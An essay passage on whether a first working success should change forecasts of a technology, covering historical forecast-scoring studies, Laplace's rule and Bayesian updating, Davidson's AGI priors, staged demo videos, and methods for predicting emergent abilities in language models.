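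Supersonic travel shows the limits of the test. Engineers knew how to build an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, and Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. But only two airlines kept it in regular service, with 14 aircraft between them. Concorde used a lot of fuel, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Evans separately asks whether people will want a technology, and answers that they will like any new "superpower". People liked Concorde, but few could afford to fly on it.

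The test does not require a working instance. Clarke had a roadmap in 1945, before there were any satellites. The makers of car phones had a working product but no roadmap. If Evans is right, knowing the next steps matters more than having a first success, although a first success often reveals those steps.

The test is harder to apply without hindsight. In the same essay, Evans doubted that anyone had a roadmap to a computer that could answer any question, and thought this would need general AI, which was at best a few decades away. About five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which will attempt an answer to almost any question. It uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so an important part of the roadmap appeared in the year Evans was writing. Evans does acknowledge that his questions can lead to wrong answers, and voice has still not replaced the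 screen.

### How famous cases mislead

All these cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. *Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that are still visible. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 predictions about undemonstrated technologies and 50 come true, a rate of 5%. If people remember 40% of the successes but only 2% of the failures, they will remember 20 successes and 19 failures, and may think that such forecasts come true about half the time.

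People celebrate Clarke's satellites but rarely mention the atomic rockets he forecast at the end of the same paper. Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* reports that Clarke himself forgot the letter with the half-century estimate until broadcasting engineers in Sri Lanka reminded him of it in 1968. By then the satellites were in orbit. If they had never flown, the engineers would have had little reason to look for the letter. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites* traces the idea of the orbit to a 1929 book by Herman Potočnik, which Clarke cited but few people remember.

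The bias also affects forecasts made after a first success. Museums display the Wright Flyer but not most of the prototypes that nobody bought, so people may overestimate how often a demonstration leads to wide use. Evans makes a related point about inventions that critics dismiss as toys. Many important technologies looked like toys at first, but so did many things that never became important.

Famous cases can therefore refute the strict reading, but they can't show how often early forecasts succeed or whether later ones do better. To find that out, researchers have to score whole lists of forecasts, including the unremarkable and badly wrong ones.

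### Scoring whole lists

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published one such list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two grades and so counted as accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

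Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he acknowledges that their statement is ambiguous.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its capabilities had been rising and its costs falling for years. This fits the idea that forecasts that give a date need evidence that changes over time.

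Both the best and the worst forecasts on the list include some that had a working instance and some that didn't. Three of the four with the best ratings extended lasers, business computers and long-distance communication, all of which already worked in 1967. The fourth was satellite broadcasting direct to people's homes, which nobody had done. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, which nobody had achieved. Another was excavation with nuclear explosives, which the United States had already used to blast an enormous crater in 1962. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same forecasts, adds automated grocery stores, which he says are feasible but unwanted.

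Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored individual futurists rather than a single list of predictions. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results, and he graded the predictions that were clear enough to judge. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. One of Kurzweil's admirers had given him 86%, citing the same Wikipedia list of predictions that Luu used. Luu attributes the difference to generous marking, but a gap that wide is also a reason to be cautious about any single grader's score, including Luu's.

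For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold predictions, scored 100%. Luu attributes the better records mainly to deep knowledge of the subject and a habit of learning from mistakes, but he admits choosing these people from memory may have biased the comparison.

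Some of the futurists were wrong about technologies that were already routine. In 1998 Dixon predicted that people would have a huge number of phone lines at home by 2005, because lines were getting cheaper. Luu also discusses the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who argued that people could have safely predicted the car before anyone had invented the petrol engine, because steam would have worked too. This is a good argument for forecasting what a technology will do rather than how it will work, but O'Neill still wrongly expected many space colonies by about 2010.

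### Why the scores differ so much

Forecasts of military technology have apparently done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five authors or projects of the 1990s, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. At least four of the scientists rated each forecast. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies did better, averaging 0.87 against 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

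These scores measure whether a working system existed, not whether it was in routine use. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system at NASA's level 8 (complete and tested), on sale or in operation, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often adopt a weapon only when a war makes them need it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to assess. Their result is therefore evidence that people can predict which working systems will exist in 20 or 30 years, but it offers little evidence about whether they can predict how widely those systems will be used.

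A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues seems to contradict even this, but they were testing whether forecasts got the date right. According to Kott and Perconti, the study found that about 38% of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of those looking further. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the date by no more than 30% of the predicted interval, so an event forecast for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by the deadline, however early it came.

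Two forecasts in Clarke's letter of February 1945 each succeed under one rule and fail under the other. He expected relay stations in about 50 years, and they came in under 20. That forecast succeeds if the stations only had to exist by 1995, but fails under Fye's rule, which would require them to arrive between 1980 and 2010. He also thought that small satellites carrying instruments would probably come within five or ten years. Sputnik took more than twelve, which missed the ten-year deadline but was within Fye's 30% margin.

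Adoption is harder to score, and few researchers have tried. Kott and Perconti mention one exception, the TechCast project, which forecasts the year when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. It reported average errors of +3/−1 years for forecasts about ten years ahead. That is impressive and, if it holds up, a problem for the dated reading, but the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%. The reported errors also don't show how many of the technologies lacked a working instance when the forecasts were made.

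Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from any of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time, to show how hard the forecasts were. The lack of a baseline is especially serious here because a forecaster can score well by predicting small improvements to things that already work, so a high-scoring list may contain few forecasts of undemonstrated capabilities.

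None of these studies separates forecasts made with a working instance from those made without one. Kott and Perconti come closest. They suggest that information technologies may have been easier to predict partly because the technologies differed in maturity, but they didn't test this. They print all 81 statements, so a historian could check which of the predicted systems had a prototype in the 1990s. Existing hardware would not guarantee a high score. Most of the scientists rated the forecast of a combat aircraft with tilting rotors only half true, although a tilt-rotor military transport had been flying since 1989. The historian would also have to find out which systems became routine and compare forecasts that looked equally far ahead.

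Without such a study, the comparative reading rests on general impressions, and at least one of these only partly supports it. *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, suggests that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would be technically possible but too optimistic about when. It also suggests that they have shown little ability to tell which products would sell, even when a successful prototype already existed.

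## How much should a first success change a forecast?

We can use probability theory to calculate how much a first success *should* change a forecast, given stated starting assumptions, even without a study comparing forecasts made before and after such a success.

### When every try has failed

Suppose a machine has failed at a task on every try. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance that the next try succeeds, now called the *rule of succession*. After s successes in n tries, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so after eight failures and no successes it is 1/10. Simply dividing successes by tries would give an estimate of zero after even a single failure, which is plainly too hasty.

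The rule works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the first real try. It assumes that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, that the rate stays the same from try to try, and that one result doesn't affect the next.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead of a best estimate. If something has not happened in n tries, its rate is below about 3/n, at the 95% level. A machine with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and this drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A hundred failures therefore rule out rates above about 3%. They don't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is too low for most tests to detect but high enough to matter to someone who can afford a million tries. (The approximation is poor for short runs. For eight failures it gives 37.5%, and the exact limit is 31%.)

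### Eight failures, then a success

Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to the possibility that a method can never work, so a forecaster who suspects that it can't has to add that possibility separately. Suppose they assign a 50% probability to the method never being able to work and 50% to it having an unknown success rate, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The method then fails eight times. If it can never work, eight failures were certain. If it has an unknown success rate p, the chance of eight failures is the average of (1 − p)⁸ over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/9. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of eight failures, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "never" and 0.5 × 1/9 ≈ 0.056 for the alternative. The first figure is 90% of the total, so the probability that the method can never work is now 90%. The chance that the ninth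 try succeeds is the remaining 10% multiplied by Laplace's 1/10, or 1%.

If the ninth try succeeds, the probability of "never" falls to zero. Laplace's rule, applied to one success in nine tries, then gives an expected success rate of 2/11, or about 18%.

The chance of success on the next try has therefore risen from 1% to 18%. Most of this rise comes from ruling out the possibility that the method never works, which multiplies the estimate by ten. The forecaster's estimate of how often the method works, if it works at all, has less than doubled, from 10% to 18%. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 45%, and there is only about a 1% chance that the method works more than half the time. Establishing how reliable the method is will take many more tries.

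The same calculation for shorter and longer runs of failure gives these results:

| Failures before the first success | Probability of "never" just before it | Chance that the next try succeeds | Expected success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 8 | 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 98 | 99% | 0.01% | 2% |

A success after 98 failures is much more surprising than one after eight, but it is also a sign of a less reliable method.

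The 50% starting point is arbitrary. Someone who initially gave "never" a 99% chance would have been 99.9% sure of it after eight failures. But after the success, this person and the original forecaster would agree completely, because the success rules out "never" for both and they share the same view of the possible success rates. Only someone who initially gave "never" a 100% chance could not learn from the success.

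This is a good argument for the comparative reading. Before the success, forecasts depend heavily on opinions about whether the method can work, and the success makes those opinions irrelevant. A defender of the strict reading might add that the 1% forecast was never justified, because it came from an arbitrary starting point. That is fair in this example, where the forecaster knew only the results, but less fair when a theory or a natural example gives grounds for a starting point.

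### From possible to routine

Suppose the forecaster thinks that if the method can work at all, it has a 30% chance of becoming routine within ten years. After eight failures, when the chance that it can work is 10%, they should put the chance of routine use at 10% × 30%, or 3%. After the success, which shows that the method can work, they should put it at 30%.

Now suppose they were already 95% sure, from theory, that the method could work. The success would then raise their forecast only from 28.5% to 30%. A first success should therefore change a forecast most when people seriously doubted that it was possible. By the late 1950s, few rocket engineers doubted that a satellite could relay a telephone call, so the first success gave them little new evidence.

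In both cases the forecast stops at 30%, because the success gives no information about price, demand or reliability. A real success often gives some, such as what the attempt cost, and this can move the 30% up or down. The success also ends the wait for a first demonstration, which matters if the forecast has a deadline.

### A new system is not just another try

The calculation assumes that all nine tries were alike. In AI they often aren't, because developers keep replacing their models. If eight older models failed and a new one succeeded, the failures are mostly evidence about the older models. Laplace's rule applied to the new model alone, with one success in one try, gives 67% instead of 18%.

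Combining results from different models can change the forecast a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 tries at Zero Energy, so Laplace's rule gives it a 13/14 chance, about 93%, of succeeding on the next try. Adding 12 failures by an older model to the count would have lowered that figure to 50%, which is a poor estimate for either model.

Ignoring the older models would also be a mistake, since their failures show that the task is hard and that a similar model may fail at it. But a forecaster has to judge how similar the models are, since neither of these rules determines that. The hypothesis of "never" also changes its meaning, because a new model's success shows only that the task is possible for that model, and the older method may still be incapable of it.

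Repeated successes by one model can make a forecast too optimistic. If the model solves one puzzle ten times, all ten successes may depend on the same lucky feature of that puzzle, so they are weaker evidence about other puzzles than successes on ten different ones would be.

### Putting odds on what has never happened

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to extend Laplace's approach to an event with no precedent. He estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, defining AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

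Davidson first applied Laplace's rule directly. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by 2020 64 years had passed without success. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

But in 1956, the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on what counts as a try. If each month counts as a try, rather than each year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99%, although the research is the same.

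Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a starting estimate taken from history. In his model, the chance that the next try succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v), where 1/N is the chance that the first try succeeds and v is the number of "virtual successes". The larger v is, the less each failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule for a run of failures is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

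Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and v = 1, which implies even odds of success within about 300 years of effort. After 64 years without success, the chance of success is 1/364 in the next year and about 4% by 2036. He called the result a *semi-informative prior* because it uses some historical evidence but ignores the details of AI research.

To choose N, Davidson looked at several *reference classes*, or groups of similar past cases. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusted for having picked successful fields. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved problem has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought any probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable for the first year.

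He also measured tries by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so the central estimate rose to 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. After combining the methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

The main objection is that the answer depends on the reference class and the start date. If each year from 1956 counts as one try, a first-year chance of 1/1,000 gives a 1.5% chance of success by 2036, while 1/50 gives 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives about 0.2% whatever the first-year chance. Starting in 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computing power as a brain has, gives 19% if the first-year chance is 1/50.

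Davidson has a good reply about the start date. Technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so a year then should count as much less than one try. Once he adjusts for this, the millennia before 1956 amount to only a few hundred tries, and the estimate returns to between 1% and 7%. He has no comparable reply about the reference class. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of his model, concludes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result.

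The model is more useful for showing how little a long run of failures can mean. If Davidson starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure raise the probability that it is impossible to only 23%. In the earlier example, eight failures raised the probability of "never" from 50% to 90%, because that forecaster had expected an early success if the method could work at all. Failure is weak evidence against something that nobody had good reason to expect soon. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely because researchers have failed for decades is therefore relying mostly on an earlier belief about how hard the problem was.

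Davidson's estimates are odds given before a working instance, which the strict reading rules out. A defender of that reading can reply that weak reference classes don't justify the estimates, and Deutsch would reject them on principle. But they hardly undermine the dated reading, because the model spreads the probability too widely for anyone to plan around a date. It leaves out any evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, and Davidson says it could not express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. He had not tested the model on past forecasts, though he suggested doing so with technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important.

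### How many takes?

These calculations need the number of tries, which is missing from the robot videos that Brooks complains about. If a robot succeeds at a task 1% of the time, its makers have a 63% chance of getting at least one success to show from 100 filmed tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 95% chance from 300.

Suppose one robot succeeds at a task 1% of the time and another succeeds 90% of the time. If each makes a single try, announced beforehand, the better robot is 90 times as likely to succeed. But if each robot's makers can film 100 tries and choose the best, the better robot is only about 1.6 times as likely to produce a success. A viewer who doesn't know how many tries there were learns very little from a film of a success about which robot it shows.

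The film would still show that the task is possible for the robot, provided that the robot really did it, which staging or editing can put in doubt.

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X apparently driving itself through streets in California. A caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit in 2022 that the car used 3D mapping on a route chosen in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs. A test car had also crashed into a fence while trying to park itself. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla’s Autopilot claims cross the line?*, points out that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, never mentioned these failures in the video or in public comments.

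Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. But it was poor evidence even of what was possible. The failed runs should lower a viewer's estimate of how often the car could complete the route. The mapping is a more serious problem, because following one carefully mapped route doesn't show that the car can drive on streets nobody has mapped for it.

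Editing can have a similar effect. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to hold a spoken conversation about objects in front of a camera. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened its replies. The model could recognise what was in the pictures, but the video didn't demonstrate that it could hold such a conversation live.

Even a small risk of a false success matters a lot when people have good reason to doubt that something is possible. In the earlier example, a method has failed eight times and "never" stands at 90%. If there is a 1% chance that a failed attempt would look like a success, because of staging, hidden help or a scoring mistake, then an apparent success on the ninth try lowers "never" only to about 45%. The forecaster had given a real success on that try only a 1% chance, so a false one is almost as likely.

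### When a success changes what people do

A first success is evidence about a method's existing prospects, and it can also improve them by attracting money and imitators.

The Wright brothers' 1903 flight had most of its influence on other builders only after they believed it had happened. Few people saw the brothers' first flights, and many European aviators doubted their claims for years. In August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew in public in France, with Louis Blériot among the spectators. French builders soon copied the Wrights' methods of control, and Blériot flew across the Channel the following July.

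Imitators moved faster after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It was a *reasoning model*, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret but revealed that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and with more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. Alibaba followed within days and Google in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper explaining the training method, which made imitation even easier.

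It is hard to say how much o1 contributed to this. Ten weeks is a short time to develop such a model from scratch, and researchers elsewhere were already working on similar methods. After the release, they probably put more people and computing power into the approach because they now knew it would work.

A demonstration can make a practical version of a technology more likely by attracting more teams to work on it. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, independently of the others. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds within three years is about 26%. If a demonstration brings the number of teams to 20, the chance rises to about 95%, even though the problem is no easier. The gain would be smaller if the same obstacle stopped all the teams. A pioneer can also hold imitators back, as the Wrights tried to do by suing rival builders for patent infringement.

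Forecasts made after a first success may be more accurate than earlier ones partly because the success prompts the investment that makes them come true. A forecaster who expects a success soon and knows that rivals are ready to copy it can account for some of that investment beforehand.

A false success can attract money and imitators too. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The state legislature voted $5 million for research, and laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Most found nothing, and within months few physicists believed the claim.

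Imitators therefore also test the original claim. In the example with a 1% risk of a false success, one apparent success left the probability of "never" at about 45%. If a separate team also appears to succeed with the same method, that probability falls to about 4%, as long as the two teams would not make the same mistake. A second success by the original team is weaker evidence, because whatever may have produced a false result the first time could do so again.

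## Can AI tests show a capability coming before they record a success?

A language model that scores zero on a test may still have a small chance of answering each question correctly, and that chance can grow many times over before the score rises above zero. Researchers who can estimate this chance can sometimes forecast a capability before an ordinary test records a success.

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chance of a whole answer is therefore the product of the chances of its tokens. If the correct answer has five tokens and the model gives each a 10% chance, it will write that answer about once in 100,000 tries.

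Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model gets one try at each. If it answers 1 in 10,000 correctly on average, it has a 99% chance of scoring zero. A model that succeeds ten times as often still has a 90% chance of scoring zero, so the test would probably show no progress.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) define *resolution* as the smallest difference in success rate that a test can detect. Giving a model more tries lets the test detect smaller differences. They gave four small models two sets of puzzles, naming films from emoji and working out dates. With up to 10,000 tries at each puzzle, the models solved most of them at least once.

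Whether a model has demonstrated a capability depends on how many tries it gets. One success is enough, so the same model can fail a test with one try and pass it with 10,000. But a success after very many tries may mean little, because the model could have guessed. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it".

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term *emergent abilities* for abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion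 got 80%. If Wei and colleagues were right that such abilities are unpredictable, the strict reading would have good support in AI, because nobody could tell from small models' failures what larger ones would be able to do.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. Most of these tests gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all five tokens of an answer right jumps from 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved smoothly at arithmetic as their size increased. They also found that some models that had seemed to fail completely got some answers right on larger tests.

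Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit can show when a capability will arrive. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. Partial credit for such answers can make progress look smooth without showing when the model will get the sums right. Berti and colleagues also cite Du and colleagues, who still found jumps on two exam-style tests when they used continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct choice.

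More recent evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only their random starting values. Near the size at which an ability appears, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes similar sudden, random jumps during training in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

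An individual model can therefore acquire an ability abruptly even when the probability of acquiring it rises gradually with size. A forecaster who has seen only one model of each size may be misled by a lucky or unlucky start, and can at best estimate the probability that the next model will learn the task.

### Counting very rare successes

Hu and colleagues measure the low success rates of small models with a method they call PassUntil. A program generates and checks answers one at a time until it has found r correct ones. If this takes K tries, the estimated success rate is r/K. With r = 1, for example, a first success on the 20,000th try gives an estimate of 1 in 20,000. They set r to 1 or 2 to save computing, and usually stop after 100,000 tries if none has succeeded.

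This estimate is the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is rough when it rests on one success, and it is too high on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and testing stops at the first success (r = 1), the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000, because an occasional early success gives a very high estimate. Waiting for a second success lowers the average to about twice the true rate.

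To forecast from these rates, Hu and colleagues start from a *scaling law*, a regular relationship between a model's size and its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Their formula takes four steps:

1. As the number of parameters N grows, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵃ, where a is a positive number that researchers estimate from the data.
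2. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The probability of a correct token is therefore exp(−bN⁻ᵃ), where b depends on the token.
3. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so the exponents add up.
4. The success rate is therefore exp(−cN⁻ᵃ), where c is the sum of the values of b.

The derivation assumes that one way of writing the correct answer is much more likely than the others, that a is the same for every token, and that the probability of each token would approach 1 in a good enough model.

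The formula shows how steady progress can look sudden. Suppose a is 0.5 and a small model succeeds once in 100,000 tries. A model ten times the size would succeed 2.6% of the time, one a hundred times the size 32%, and one a thousand times the size 69%. On an ordinary test, the success rate would appear to stay at zero and then jump. But a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N would be a straight line, which a researcher could extend from the small models to the larger ones.

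Hu and colleagues trained two series of models ranging from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how well the largest would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that software can mark. For the first series, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%, a relative difference of 0.05%.

That was the best of four results. The same procedure missed by 1.7% on dates, 2.9% on HumanEval with the second series, and 19% on the emoji films. These forecasts came from fitting a separate curve to each problem. A simpler fit to the average of all problems missed by 9% to 21%. The predicted model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to fit the curves, so the experiment is good evidence that the curves are regular but only weakly supports extending them very far.

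PassUntil also needs at least one success. If 100,000 tries produce none, a researcher learns only that the success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. A defender of the strict reading can therefore accept the method, because every curve begins with a working instance. But if one success in 100,000 tries counts as a demonstration, the rule becomes much less restrictive in practice, since it would allow a forecast long before the capability was useful.

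Some problems were too hard for the small models to produce enough successes for a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues measured the loss on a known correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship they had found on easier problems. They still needed successes on similar problems, but not necessarily on the one they were forecasting.

The method works only when software can check the answers and when guesses almost never succeed. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, which hides any small improvement. Most of the tasks people want from AI, such as running a project or giving good advice, can't be checked automatically 100,000 times.

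### When progress speeds up

Some abilities improve faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, which the models had to work out from a few examples. On five of the tasks, progress accelerated as the models grew, which they call *accelerated emergence*, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left gaps in the curves.

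Hu and colleagues prove that if a model's success on each step of a task follows their formula, its progress on the whole task slows down relative to the formula, because the most difficult step increasingly holds it back. This contradicts the popular explanation that abilities appear suddenly because a task has many steps and the model must get them all right.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms, or "circuits", that can each solve the task. Suppose that in a small model one mechanism succeeds 1 time in 1,000 and improves slowly with size (a = 0.1), while another succeeds 1 time in 10 billion and improves quickly (a = 0.5). In a model ten times the size, the first succeeds 0.4% of the time and the second 0.07%. In a model a hundred times the size, the first succeeds 1.3% of the time and the second 10%. A researcher who had tested only the two smaller models would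 have extended the first mechanism's curve and underestimated the largest model. Even with 100,000 tries on the small model, the researcher would almost certainly not have seen the second mechanism succeed.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the results better, but it has four adjustable numbers, twice as many as the original. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their test was superficial. They fitted the curves after seeing the results and did not use them to predict how a larger model would perform.

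### Helping a weak model

Researchers who extrapolate test scores often discard results close to chance because they are so noisy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), for example, fitted its curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Its forecasts had an average error below 3 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing as the fitted ones, but the method can't be used for a capability that no model has yet shown.

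In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast abilities from models that still performed at or near chance. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

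They fine-tune saved copies of one model, taken from different points in its training, on different amounts of data. For each amount, they find the loss at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. They then fit the formula E = k(log D)ᵅ + C, where E is this loss, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are numbers estimated from the results. To forecast the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

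They tested this on four sets of questions. They made the forecasts with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 *nats* (the unit they use for loss) of the true point. The method worked up to 4.3 times ahead in computing for exam questions in many subjects and 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

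An error of 0.1 nats may matter more than it sounds. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats can separate models that differ more than fourfold in size, an error of 0.1 nats could greatly change what a developer has to spend. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Meta released no larger LLaMA 2 model.

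A defender of the strict reading might say that a fine-tuned model doing the task already counts as a working instance, since the definition allows any amount of help. This is reasonable, but less convincing when the help is part of the answer, because a model that completes somebody else's solution has not done the whole task.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models this kind of help. They put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly as they give more help, even for models that score near zero without it, and more help has much the same effect as a larger model. They fit one formula to both help and size, and then set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model will do alone.

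Their most ambitious forecast was for a model that scored 25.9% on school mathematics. They predicted its score to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several tests and families of models, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

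The main comparisons leave out families in which even the largest model scored zero, on the grounds that a zero is trivial to predict. But those are the cases where the method could raise a false alarm, so they matter to anyone using it as a warning.

Hints also require somebody to have solved the problem already. The 3-point forecast relied on a stronger model that was given the worked solution. The method can therefore forecast a capability that is new to AI but familiar to people, such as solving school mathematics problems. It can't help forecast whether AI will find the first cure for a disease or the first proof of a theorem.

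Another approach is to look inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models and watched for a component that attends to the previous token. Models need this component for *induction*, which here means continuing a sequence from earlier in the text. The time the component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically about 15% of the training run in advance.

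This forecast relies on a working part, like the earlier example of the five-part machine, and has the same weakness. Howe also trained ten models in which the component was useful for something else and induction was blocked. The component formed in all ten, giving ten false alarms. Requiring further signs eliminated the false alarms, but that depends on knowing which parts an ability needs, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that matter.

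### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. A behaviour that never occurred in the test can then occur every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such behaviour from the test alone.

They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, which is how likely it is to produce the behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they fit a line to the ten highest in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

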